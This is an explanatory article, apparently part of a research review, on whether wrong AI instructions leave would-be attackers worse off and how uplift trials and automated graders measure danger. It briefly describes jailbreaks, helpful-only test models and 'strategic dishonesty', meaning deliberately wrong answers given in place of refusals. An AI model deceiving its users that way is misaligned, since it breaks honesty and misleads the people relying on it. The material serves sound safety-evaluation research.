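# Whether wrong instructions from AI models set attackers back, and whether danger scores miss it

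## What is uplift, and when is it negative?

Large language models are computer programs that learn statistical patterns from enormous amounts of text and use them to write new text. People ask them for many kinds of instructions, and a few want instructions for a biological, chemical or computer attack. AI developers and governments therefore try to measure uplift, which is how much a model would help such a person. But the instructions may be wrong, and someone who follows them can end up worse off than without the model. This is called negative uplift, and a harmless task can illustrate it.

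A gardening page, *Don't ask an AI for plant advice*, reproduces a chatbot's method for propagating a spider plant. The gardener is told to pick leaves with several sets of leaflets, cut off the tip, strip the lower leaflets, stand the stem in water, change the water every few days and wait a few weeks for roots. Spider plants do not have leaflets, though the method reads like a manual. Suppose Ruth follows this advice as closely as she can, while her neighbour Tom looks up the same question with a search engine, learns that the plant grows small plantlets on long runners, and pots one that afternoon. Six weeks later, Tom has a new plant, while Ruth has a jar of limp leaves. She would have done better without the chatbot, even though much of its advice (clean water, indirect light) was sound.

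### Uplift as a comparison

Uplift is the change in an attacker's speed, cost or chance of success that comes from using a model. The baseline is what the same person could do without the model, usually with internet search alone. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, argue that safety research should measure uplift because alarming text from a model adds little if a search engine would have found the same thing. Developers' safety rules use similar language. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one that sets its danger threshold at "material uplift (beyond other publicly available research or tools)", and criticises it for not specifying how much uplift is material.

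Whether uplift is negative can depend on the baseline. The Autopian's *Here's Why You Shouldn't Blindly Trust AI For Car Repair* describes a woman whose car went dead after she changed a sun visor, and whose husband probably wasted a lot of time on an AI's advice. The writer complains that an old-fashioned car forum would have served them better. Compared with having no help at all, the same advice might have looked harmless.

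Uplift compares how well people do with the model (A) to how well they do without it (H), either as a difference, A − H, or as a ratio, A ÷ H. Vaccaro and colleagues prefer the ratio, where 1.0 means no change and 5.0 means that people do five times as well. Uplift is negative when the difference is below zero or, equivalently, when the ratio is below one. The size of the effect can look very different on the two measures. A fall in the chance of success from 2% to 1% and a fall from 60% to 59% are both differences of one percentage point, but the ratios are 0.5 and about 0.98.

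If a person had no chance of success without the model and has some chance with it, the ratio of the two chances is infinite, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat that as a warning sign of a new capability. A chance of success cannot drop below zero, so uplift in that chance can be negative only for an attacker who had some chance to begin with. Bad instructions can still waste the time and money of an attacker who had no chance, or injure him.

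So the sign depends on which outcome one looks at. A model might cut the planning from six weeks to two, send its user to buy the wrong equipment, and leave the chance of success where it was. Uplift is then positive for time, negative for money and zero for success. An error about safety raises the risk of injury, and an error about what attracts attention raises the risk of arrest. (For time, money and risk the ratio has to be turned upside down, since a bigger number is worse.)

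Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) measure such outcomes separately in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). Experts score written attack plans for accuracy, completeness and likelihood of success, and separately for the chance that security forces would stop the plot. The baseline for people who plan with the model from the start is a group that had only a search engine, while the baseline for people who use the model to revise an existing plan is their own earlier effort. A model could therefore help people start a plan but hinder them in revising one. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) also recommends taking several measurements at key points along a procedure, and basing them on an explicit account of the risk that concerns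 the researchers.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) points out that "uplift" implies improvement, whereas a "treatment effect", the usual term for what a trial measures, can be negative, null or positive. Study designs also focus on improvement. Under the rule of Gupta and colleagues, uplift counts as material only if the increase is statistically significant and covers at least a tenth of the scale, so an equally large fall does not count. Vaccaro and colleagues advise researchers to recruit enough people to detect the smallest increase that would matter for safety, and give a fivefold increase as an example. This is sensible if missing a dangerous model is the worst mistake, but a trial just large enough to detect a fivefold increase could easily miss a model that halves its users' chances of success.

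### Four kinds of answer

A useless answer consists of generalities or obvious nonsense. The user loses a few minutes and goes back to the search engine, so uplift is close to zero.

A refusal, where the model declines to answer, also leaves the user at the baseline. The user cannot mistake a refusal for instructions, so he does not spend weeks following it. Neither a refusal nor a useless answer is negative uplift, because failing to help an attacker does not set him back.

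A wrong answer can set someone back if they believe it, act on it, and give up a better option to do so. Ruth met all three conditions. If she had known that spider plants have no leaflets, the chatbot's reply would have been useless but would not have set her back. Most wrong answers are accidents, but a model may also answer a harmful request with deliberately wrong content instead of refusing, which researchers call strategic dishonesty. The motive makes no difference to the user if the errors are equally hard to spot.

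*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) notes that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, ranks a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. This ranking implies that bad information can be worse than none, but it concerns answers in general and reflects what OpenAI wants from its models, not a measured effect on attackers.

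Partly right answers are the difficult case because their uplift can be positive or negative. Tom's Guide's *I asked ChatGPT to make a copycat Chick-fil-A recipe* describes spending over an hour on a chicken sandwich from a recipe that had detailed instructions, professional-looking measurements and explanations of why certain ingredients mattered, but left out a key ingredient. An experienced cook might have noticed the omission, corrected it and benefited from the recipe, while a beginner would end up with a disappointing meal.

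Much depends on whether the correct parts are useful by themselves. If one title in a list of ten books to read is invented, the other nine are still good. In a knitting pattern, however, each step has to fit with all the others, according to Plagiarism Today's *The AI Invasion of Knitting and Crochet* (2025). The AI cannot test the pattern after writing it, so sellers now offer patterns that are physically impossible to make. A critical failure is an error that by itself makes the whole procedure fail, and the correct steps around it may only keep the person working. How long they do so depends partly on the feedback delay, the time between a wrong step and the first sign that it was wrong. This delay was about an hour for the sandwich and is weeks for the plant.

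### Why the errors sound confident

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* defines hallucinations as plausible but false statements that language models generate. They are plausible because in the first stage of development, pretraining, a model learns to continue text in a likely way by predicting the next word in a huge collection of text. Sharpton, Davis and Alexiev (2026), in *A practical risk framework for large language model use*, explain to life scientists that the same mechanism produces accurate and invented content with equal confidence, and that the model gives no reliable signal to tell them apart.

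Errors in the training text are part of the trouble. Kalai and colleagues prove that errors would arise even without them. Their argument turns a model that writes text into one that judges it. Take all plausible texts and divide them into the valid ones, V, and the errors, E. A language model assigns a probability to every text, so it can serve as a crude judge: call a text valid if its probability exceeds one divided by the number of errors. Then give this judge a test that is half valid texts from the training distribution and half random errors. The theorem states that

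error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in judging − |V|/|E| − δ

The term |V|/|E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, δ, measures the mismatch between the model's probabilities and the real frequencies, and pretraining tends to keep it small. When both are small, the remaining term sets a minimum error rate for the writer. Where no pattern separates true statements from false ones, the judge must do badly, so the writer must produce falsehoods.

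Models rarely misspell words because spelling follows patterns, but they can't work out a person's birthday from a pattern. In a simplified setting, Kalai and colleagues show that a model fresh from pretraining should hallucinate about such facts at least about as often as the share of them that appear exactly once in its training text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. It rarely gets capital cities wrong, since they appear many times. An obscure detail of laboratory technique is presumably more like a birthday than a capital. Sharpton and colleagues report that hallucination appears to be more common on obscure topics, though they call the evidence unsettled.

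Later stages of training reduce these errors, but the usual way of scoring models works against this. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and zero for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, so guessing always scores higher than admitting ignorance. Suppose instead that each error loses L points. A guess then earns p − L(1 − p) on average, which is above zero only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). With a penalty of three points, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. Developers mostly compare their models on tests without a penalty, which favours models that guess.

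In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, an earlier version of the argument, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) compare the guesses to a student's bluffs in an exam, which tend to be overconfident and specific, such as "September 30" when "sometime in autumn" would be honest. Training on human approval may add to the problem. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026), in its review of explanations, notes that such training optimises for whatever raters reward, and that raters prefer answers that agree with them. Together, fluency, detail and technical tone give an answer surface plausibility, meaning that it looks correct whether or not it is.

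Asking the model how sure it is may not solve this, because the model generates that answer the same way it generated the instructions. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that models learn from training text how people sound when they are sure, but not how often those people are correct. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared the confidence that 30 publicly available models stated with the probabilities the models computed internally. On individual questions, the average correlation was only 0.135. Their tasks were mostly short classification questions, so the figure may not carry over to long procedures or to the best commercial systems. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) warns that people may overtrust a precise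 number even when such numbers are reliable on average.

Current assistants can search the web and run code, which removes some errors. Sharpton and colleagues think these tools move the problem of checking but don't solve it, since a model can misread the page it finds. A model that runs a program can at least detect a crash, but it has no comparable way to check what is in Ruth's jar.

### How researchers stand in for an attack

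Researchers can't let people carry out attacks to measure uplift, so they use substitutes. Some trials take place in a wet lab, where participants use real materials to do a harmless task that resembles the dangerous one. In others, participants only write plans, on paper or on a computer, and experts judge the plans without anyone carrying them out. Many participants are novices, with little or no hands-on training in the task.

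A trial in which the model keeps refusing reveals little about what information it could provide. To avoid refusals, researchers can use a helpful-only model, a test version without the training to refuse harmful requests. An outsider who has only the public version may try a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to answer a request it was trained to refuse. Answers obtained by the two methods may differ in quality.

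Somebody must then score the answers. Experts are slow and expensive, so many studies use an automated grader, which is a language model or classifier that scores another model's answers. The grader often gives partial credit, with points for each correct part whether or not the whole works. A twenty-step procedure with a critical failure in one step could score 95% and never work. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* also warns that AI can raise scores through superficial fluency or verbosity. A grader that trusts a confident manual, as Ruth did, would make the same mistake.

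There are two separate questions: whether wrong answers leave attackers worse off than they would have been by themselves, and whether scores that reward plausibility overstate a model's danger. The scores could be badly inflated even if wrong answers never set an attacker back, because useless answers can look good.

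## How can a wrong instruction leave an attacker worse off than none?

Ruth lost six weeks to a method that could not work. A wrong instruction can waste an attacker's time in the same way. It can also draw him away from a method that would have worked, or get him hurt or caught.

### Waste, misdirection and danger

A user who trusts a wrong plan because it looks complete buys what it lists, works through the steps, and days or weeks later has nothing to show for it. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, observed the start of this process in a trial where novices did harmless laboratory tasks. The AI models often generated incorrect sequences and reagents. Participants with access to the models made their first requests for materials sooner than those with only the internet, but asked for the correct materials about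 equally often. A wrong request did little to set them back, because the laboratory supplied everything from its own stock. Someone working alone would have had to pay for each wrong order and wait for it to arrive.

A wrong instruction misdirects a user only if he would otherwise have done something better. He may give up a workable approach because the model recommends another or calls the workable one impossible. He may also become so sure of an answer that he stops looking. In *Foundation models may exhibit staged progression in novel CBRN threat disclosure*, Esvelt (2025) gave twelve biologists with graduate training an hour to predict the consequences of a hypothetical biological threat, before experts had published their own findings on it. Ten could use both the web and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5, while two had only the web. The people with the model were most often misled by a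 false claim that seemed to settle the matter, and they overlooked several factors that pointed the other way. They averaged 28.5 points out of 100, against 43.5 for the two without the model. With only two people in one group, the difference is not statistically significant, so the study illustrates misdirection but does not show that the model lowered scores. When Esvelt, who already knew the answer, questioned the same model himself, its summary scored 80.

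Advice that ends a search too early can harm even a person who reasons perfectly. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (Chen, Lin and Huang, 2026) models a person who receives advice from an AI, knows exactly how reliable it is, decides how much more information to pay for, and then acts. Advice can lower the expected quality of the final decision when the world can be in three states, but not when it can be in only two (say, the method works or it doesn't). One example is a medical treatment that is mildly useful for one kind of patient, harmful for another and very useful for a third. Without advice, the person would do best to pay for tests before deciding. Advice can make them just sure enough to skip the tests, although testing would have led to better decisions on average. In another example, the person keeps searching but investigates a less important distinction.

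Chen and colleagues also show that decisions can get worse before they get better as the advice becomes more informative. A fairly good model could therefore lead to worse decisions than a poor one. Their measure leaves out the effort the person saves by searching less, so he may be content with a worse decision. An attacker choosing among several methods faces more than two possibilities, and unlike the person in the theorem, he has to guess how reliable the advice is. If he overestimates its reliability, he can be worse off even when there are only two possibilities.

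A wrong instruction can injure the attacker, for example by leaving out a precaution. It can also expose him, because a failed attempt leads to more purchases, more questions to suppliers and more attempts, each of which gives somebody a chance to notice. If, purely for illustration, every purchase had a 3% chance of prompting a report to the police, five purchases would carry a 14% chance of at least one report, and fifteen would carry a 37% chance. The trial by Hong and colleagues could not measure this risk because it left out the acquisition of materials.

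### When do the losses outweigh the gains?

An attacker also gets right answers, so wrong ones leave the attacker worse off overall only if the losses they cause exceed the gains from the right ones. A calculation with invented numbers can illustrate this.

Suppose that advice is right with probability q and then saves G days compared with the baseline. If it is wrong, the user notices with probability d and loses only c days. Otherwise he loses L days. On average, the advice gains him

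qG − (1 − q)(dc + (1 − d)L)

days, so uplift is negative when

qG < (1 − q)(dc + (1 − d)L)

A wrong answer causes an average loss of K = dc + (1 − d)L, and the user breaks even at an accuracy of K ÷ (G + K). Suppose right advice saves ten days, a noticed error sets the user back one day and an unnoticed error sets them back thirty.

| How the user discovers errors | Average cost of a wrong answer | Accuracy needed to break even |
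|---|---|---|
| Notices one in ten | 27.1 days | 73% |
| Notices nine in ten | 3.9 days | 28% |
| Notices every error at once, as when a program will not run | 1 day | 9% |
| Notices one in ten, but the others cost three days instead of thirty | 2.8 days | 22% |

A test of the model's accuracy alone can't tell us whether uplift is positive or negative, because identical answers could save one user time and set another back. If half the answers are right, someone who notices one error in ten loses about eight and a half days per answer, on average, while someone who notices nine in ten gains about three. The model would have to be right 81% of the time for the less observant user to gain as much. The bottom row of the table shows that quick feedback can make up for being poor at spotting errors in advance, because the user finds out about them before losing much time.

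When the saving G is large, the chance of noticing d is probably small. A novice gains most from right advice, since he would take longest to work it out himself, but he is also least likely to recognise an error. In *Bio hazards*, Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who collected oral histories of cold-war bioweapons programmes, says that users who need a model's help won't know when its advice is bad.

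Psychologists have looked for a similar break-even point in automated decision aids. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work that puts it at a reliability of about 70–75%, below which people may do worse with an aid than without one. In the paper's own experiment, people sorting shapes on a screen took slightly longer to reach correct answers with an aid that was right half the time than with no aid. The 73% in the table is close to the earlier estimate only by coincidence, because it was calculated from invented numbers. But the research is relevant to the calculation's assumption that users follow the advice. Anyone who knew that an aid was below the break-even point could ignore it, but Zhang and colleagues note that people often rely on flawed automation anyway, to save their attention for other tasks.

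Injury and arrest are hard to measure in days. One crude way to include them is to count more days lost for each unnoticed error. If each one counted as 200 days lost instead of thirty, even the user who notices nine errors in ten would need advice that is right 68% of the time.

### How soon the failure shows

A program crash is the easiest failure for an attacker to deal with. An error message appears within seconds and often shows which line caused it, so a wrong answer may set him back only a few minutes.

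A program can also run to the end without doing its job. A backup script might report success every night while copying empty folders, and its owner would find out only when the disk failed. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found a milder version of this in short programming exercises. They had AI models write many solutions, kept the ones that passed the usual tests, and then ran a larger set of tests. The larger set showed that some of these solutions were wrong, and weaker models produced more of the wrong ones. So attackers do not always get quick feedback, because a program aimed at somebody else's computer may fail there, where its user can't see what happened.

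A wrong instruction can set someone back further in laboratory work, because the failure may appear weeks later with no obvious cause. When Ruth's leaves go limp, she could blame the water, the light, the season or her own clumsiness. If she still trusts the chatbot, she may start again with fresh leaves, follow the same bad method more carefully and lose another six weeks.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) compared how often an AI model changed people's minds with and without feedback on the correct answers. Students answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with a model that the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer. For some students, the model argued for the wrong answer in each of the first four conversations. When these students learned the correct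 answer after every conversation, the model's success rate at changing their minds fell from 56% in the first conversation to 35% in the fourth. Without feedback, people did not learn to distrust it. A consistently wrong model persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for a consistently right one.

These percentages may not apply to accidental errors in instructions, since the model's advice was meant to persuade and the students had little at stake. The effect of feedback is more relevant. Jones and colleagues point out that feedback in ordinary life may come late or never, and that a failure can have several causes besides the advice.

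Participants in the trial by Hong and colleagues could attempt each task as often as they liked, and for one task they could submit samples for analysis every day and get the results within 24 hours. An attacker working in secret may have no such service, or may not want strangers to see his samples. The same wrong answers would then set him back more than they did the participants, so the trial may understate this effect.

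### Asking again, or asking another model

An attacker whose first attempt fails can ask the model again. This may get him a working answer in the end, but it does not by itself make uplift positive. Suppose he keeps trying until an answer works, and each new answer is right with probability q regardless of the ones before. He will fail (1 − q)/q times on average before he succeeds, so his average gain is

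G − K(1 − q)/q

days. This is negative in exactly the same cases as before. The working answer saves him ten days, but the failures on the way to it have cost him more than that.

Weeding out wrong answers before acting on them helps much more. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) had models attempt the same problems repeatedly and found that they sometimes solved problems on which 1% or less of their attempts succeeded. But someone still has to identify the correct solutions. On two sets of maths problems, the models eventually produced at least one correct solution for more than 95% of the problems, while simple methods of choosing among the solutions stopped improving after about 100 attempts.

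Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives a limit on how far such selection can go. Suppose that a user accepts a right answer with probability t and a wrong one with probability f, and keeps asking until he accepts one. The answer he ends up with is right with probability

qt ÷ (qt + (1 − q)f)

Asking again mainly helps people who can already tell good answers from bad ones. Suppose a model is right half the time, and a user never rejects a right answer and asks again whenever he rejects a wrong one. If he spots nine errors in ten (f = 0.1), he ends up with a right answer 91% of the time. If he spots only one in ten (f = 0.9), that falls to 53%, barely better than the 50% he would get by accepting the first answer.

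Even these figures assume that each new answer is independent of the earlier ones. Iyengar reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small publicly available model, on average solves a maths problem in 27% of attempts. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts at each would solve 96% of them. The actual figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. Asking for an explanation may not help either. In Esvelt's study, a smaller Anthropic model kept giving the same wrong conclusion even when he repeatedly asked it for explanations and examples.

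Asking several models may not expose a wrong answer, because their errors overlap. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer 98.4% of the time, but the vote could not identify which one. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a similar pattern in forecasts by three well-known models, whose errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with roughly 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Better models may not remove this problem, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tend to agree more in their mistakes. Using other models as judges may not help either. Iyengar found that a third of wrong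 answers to a set of maths problems fooled at least six of eight AI judges.

The objection still has some force. A multiple-choice question has only a few wrong answers, so two models can easily give the same one. A long set of instructions can be wrong in many more ways, and two models that make different mistakes will contradict each other. Comparing them gives the user an easy way to notice a problem, even if he can't tell which model is right.

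Each further attempt is also another chance to accept a wrong answer. Stroebl and colleagues awarded one point for a correct program and deducted up to eight for a wrong program that passed the usual tests. With a penalty, the best number of attempts was often five or fewer, even though making an attempt deducted no points. For weak models and high penalties it could be zero, meaning it was better not to use the model. The models tested were from 2024. Stronger models produced fewer wrong programs that passed, so current ones may be worth more attempts. Where a perfect check exists, such as a program that verifies mathematical proofs, an extra attempt can't lead to accepting a wrong answer. An attacker whose program either visibly works or crashes has a nearly perfect check.

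### Attackers with little to lose

Wrong advice can't do much to lower a weak attacker's chance of success, because that chance is already low and can't fall below zero. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, five of the 76 people with internet access alone (6.6%) completed the core series of tasks. The models could have lowered that rate by at most 6.6 percentage points, but could have raised it by more than 93. For most novices facing a hard laboratory procedure, then, negative uplift in the chance of success is impossible or too small to measure.

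Wrong instructions can lower an attacker's chance of success more on part of a project than on the whole. On one task in the trial, 55% of the people without a model succeeded, so bad advice could have lowered that rate a lot. The baseline also includes anything else the attacker might have done. Someone who spends a year on an ambitious plan that can't work may have given up a simpler plan that could have worked.

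A wrong answer may also be partly useful. It may contain the correct technical vocabulary, which improves searches, or point to a real source, and a failed attempt may rule something out. Suppose these by-products save the user five days. For the user who notices one error in ten, the average delay from a wrong answer falls from 27.1 days to 22.1, and his break-even accuracy falls from 73% to 69%. For the user who notices every error at once, a wrong answer previously caused a delay of only one day, so it now saves him four days, and uplift is positive however inaccurate the model is.

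An attacker learns the most from a failure when he can see its cause, so the objection is strong for code that crashes and much weaker for slow laboratory work. If a twenty-step procedure produces nothing, he learns only that at least one step was wrong, and he may blame his own technique.

### Many attackers and one success

If a hundred people attempt an attack, perhaps only one has to succeed for the result to be a catastrophe. Wrong answers can still set attackers back as a group. If the same hundred people try and each one's chance of success falls, the chance that at least one succeeds falls too.

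A model may affect people very differently. Suppose each of the hundred people has a 1% chance of success without the model. The chance that at least one succeeds is then 63%. Now suppose the model misleads 99 of them so badly that they have no chance, but the remaining person can spot its errors and has a 90% chance with its help. The average chance per person has fallen from 1% to 0.9%, so average uplift is negative, yet the chance of at least one success has risen to 90%. The example is extreme, but it shows why an average over novices can miss the danger from a few capable users.

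A model might also increase the number of people who try. If its confident instructions halved each person's chance of success from 1% to 0.5% but raised the number of people trying from 100 to 300, the chance of at least one success would rise from 63% to 78%, even though each of the original 100 would be worse off. An ordinary uplift trial can't detect this effect because the researchers recruit the participants and assign them the task, whether or not a model would have led them to try it.

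## Do wrong answers set people back in controlled trials?

In the summer of 2025, 153 novices spent eight weeks in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, trying to learn techniques that biologists usually teach one another. Hong and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation Active Site, randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Four in five participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. The models were the leading ones from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI at the time. They ran without safety classifiers, which are separate programs that block dangerous requests and answers. All participants took a four-hour course in using such models before learning which group they were in.

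Participants worked alone on five harmless tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The first was a warm-up in measuring small volumes of liquid. The next three formed the core sequence: growing cells, joining pieces of DNA (molecular cloning) and producing a harmless virus. The last was measuring the amount of RNA in a sample. The researchers stated the goal of each task but gave no instructions, and participants had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

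### Four successes against five

The main outcome was the number of people who completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%), a ratio of 0.79. This estimate indicates negative uplift, but the data also fit zero or positive uplift. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true ratios that fit the data, runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so models could cut a novice's chance of success by about three quarters or more than double it. Two more successes among the model users would have made the estimated uplift positive. If models made no difference, chance alone would produce a result at least this unfavourable to them about half the time.

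The trial could hardly have proved harm on this outcome, however misleading the models' answers were. Hong and colleagues planned a one-sided test, which can detect only a benefit. Five people in the other group succeeded, so the same test run in the other direction would have found statistically significant harm only if all 77 model users had failed. If one model user had succeeded, the probability of so large a gap arising by chance would have been about 10%, above the usual 5% limit.

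The tasks were much harder than the researchers had expected. They had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them, and a panel of experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. At the actual rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Results for the separate tasks are more informative, because more people completed them. (The counts for individual tasks follow from the published differences and ratios.)

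| Task | With models (of 77) | Internet only (of 76) | Ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids | 63 | 59 | 1.05 | 0.89 to 1.25 |
| Growing cells | 53 | 42 | 1.25 | 0.97 to 1.62 |
| Joining DNA | 12 | 14 | 0.85 | 0.42 to 1.69 |
| Producing the virus | 14 | 9 | 1.54 | 0.72 to 3.29 |
| Measuring RNA | 8 | 5 | 1.58 | 0.57 to 4.43 |
| All three core tasks | 4 | 5 | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |

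The best evidence against harm comes from the task of growing cells. Over half of the people without models succeeded, so a large drop among the model users would have been easy to see. The model users did better, succeeding about six days sooner on average and typically needing three attempts rather than four. The difference in success rates narrowly missed significance (p = 0.059), but it was significant among the 128 people who attended nearly all the sessions, at 80% against 63%. The lower end of the interval is only a 3% reduction in the chance of success with models. It is hard to argue from these figures that the models' mistakes did novices serious harm on this task.

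Hong and colleagues also divided the last four tasks into 22 steps and counted how many people reached each one. At 21 of the steps, the share who got there was larger among the model users than in the other group. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because more of the model users started the tasks, and a group that is ahead at one step tends to stay ahead at the next. The lead still suggests that models helped people get started, and it is difficult to reconcile with the idea that wrong answers generally stopped them early on.

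After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They assumed that the effects on different tasks are related, so a fairly clear result on one task influences the estimates for the others, and they allowed for differences in skill between participants. They estimate that a novice with AI models is 1.42 times as likely to succeed on a typical task of this kind as a novice without them (interval 0.74 to 2.62). For the core sequence, the estimate is 1.32 (interval 0.69 to 2.35).

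The estimate for the core sequence rose from 0.79 to 1.32 because the analysis also uses results from the tasks on which model users did well. This is reasonable if models affect all the tasks in a similar way, but less so if they are good at explaining how to grow cells and bad at choosing pieces of DNA. Even with the results from other tasks included, the analysis gives a probability of about 22% that models do not improve a novice's chance of completing the core sequence.

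### Where the models went wrong

The models' errors were most visible in the task of joining DNA. Participants could get usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but joining DNA required the models to analyse sequences and recommend particular fragments and chemicals, which they often got wrong. As a result, the model users' early lead in requesting materials did not become a lead in requesting the correct ones. Joining DNA was also the only task that fewer people completed in the model group than in the control group, and its final step was the only one of 22 steps at which the model users were behind.

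An intermediate goal in this task was to make at least one of two products with no more than ten mistakes in the important parts of its sequence. Twenty-two model users achieved this, compared with 18 of the others. To complete the task, participants had to make both products without any such mistakes. Of those who reached the intermediate goal, 12 of the 22 model users (55%) completed the task, compared with 14 of the 18 others (78%). These results suggest that a model may help people through the general procedure but fail on details that have to be exactly right.

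But the difference may instead have arisen because the models helped some weaker participants reach the intermediate goal. Without a model, these people would have failed earlier, so their later failure would not mean that the model had set them back. Random assignment no longer guarantees a fair comparison when we look only at the people who reached that goal. With 40 people in all, the difference may also be due to chance.

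Between the second week and the eighth, the model users' belief that the models were helping them declined, while the people without models became more convinced that models would have helped. Since both groups reported similar effort and frustration, Hong and colleagues attribute the decline to the models' limitations and not to the difficulty of the work. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. But the model users' disappointment is weak evidence of negative uplift, because someone who expects an expert assistant and gets a mediocre one will be disappointed even if it saves some time.

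The models may have displaced some better sources, since their users searched the internet less than the other participants did. However, these users could go back to searching at any time, and they kept watching videos. If the models had mostly done harm, the heaviest users should have done worst, but participants who used the models more were no less likely to succeed at growing cells. Each standard increase in use was associated with 1.39 times the odds of success, although the interval, from 0.71 to 2.73, includes no effect and some harm. This comparison is also not controlled, because people who ask more questions may be keener or may be having more trouble.

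### Two very small studies

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre. Ten employees who had never worked in a wet lab tried to get harmless bacteria to produce a protein. The work took three days, and participants could make two attempts. Five had the internet and OpenAI's ChatGPT o1, and five had only the internet. Three of the model users and one of the others got through all three days on the first attempt. After two attempts, four of the model users and three of the others had done so.

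These numbers lean towards positive uplift but do not establish it. With five people in each group, even four successes against one would not be statistically significant. An expert also gave brief guidance to anyone who was stuck. This is sensible in a pilot study, but it removes much of the harm that a wrong answer could do, because the expert can correct a mistake before it wastes much time.

Participants complained that the model slowed them down because its answers were long and overly detailed, so they had to hunt for the part they needed. Wrong answers caused confusion instead, and the paper does not estimate how much time they lost to it. Most of this confusion came from an earlier version of ChatGPT that the researchers tried while designing the study. It communicated by video and voice, and it confidently told volunteers to press buttons that did not exist. The researchers write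 that switching to o1 with its web research feature seemed to solve the problem.

In the study, one person with the model and one without it completed every step and seemed to have succeeded, but a final chemical analysis found none of the protein. Counting only confirmed products, the result was three against two. An attacker without access to such an analysis might have thought he had succeeded. Because this happened once in each group, it can't be blamed on AI.

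Esvelt's study leans the other way. Ten biologists who assessed a hypothetical threat with a model averaged 28.5 points, while two who had only the web averaged 43.5. Esvelt also graded an old magazine article on the subject as if a participant had submitted it, and it scored 36, higher than the average for biologists with a model.

One person's score can change a mean of two people a lot. If either of them had scored 30 points lower, the two groups would have had the same mean. The grader was the same AI model that ten of the participants had used, though it worked from a scoring guide based on the experts' report. It is unclear whether using this model raised or lowered the scores of answers that resembled its own.

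The model's false claim may also have confirmed what many biologists would have assumed anyway, so the participants might have made the same mistake without it. Esvelt reports that all 43 experts who eventually described the threat had doubted it at first. Showing that the model made participants do worse would require many more people in the group without it. A low score also meant that a participant understood a threat poorly after one hour, not that an attack had failed.

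### When nobody carries out the plan

Trials of computer-based tasks have found much larger benefits. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems from eight sets of tests, with up to 13 hours for the longest. The novices did some of the work with several leading models and some with only the internet. The ten participants without a scientific or technical background alternated between the two conditions, while the other 47, who could write computer programs, mostly did one task each in one condition.

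Zhang and colleagues report that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without them, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87. This figure is a ratio of odds, where the odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. Accuracy was about 5% without models and just over 17% with them, or roughly three and a half times as high. On a test of troubleshooting in virology, novices averaged 0.051 without models and 0.277 with them, while experts who had only the internet averaged 0.222. The comparison with experts is somewhat unfair, because the experts had 15 to 30 minutes for a question and the novices had up to an hour and a half. But the comparison between the two groups of novices leaves little doubt that models help people answer questions of this kind.

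When participants with models said they were 100% confident in an answer, they were right only about 45% of the time, compared with about 35% for participants without models. But people with models reported near-total confidence much more often, so these percentages do not show which group made more confident mistakes.

The models did not raise scores on one of the eight sets, a single long exercise in experimental design with six parts. Novices with models averaged 0.534 and those without averaged 0.582, a difference that is not statistically significant. Those without models did better on three parts, and those with models did better on one. The exercise resembled a real project more than the short questions did, and each part followed from the one before.

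Zhang and colleagues suggest a simpler reason. They had given every participant the most important scientific paper on the subject, so the group without models already had the best source and only needed to understand it. The instructions for one part left something out, which makes the scores harder to interpret. Still, a model adds less when its user already has a good source, and its errors can do more harm because the user could have done well without it.

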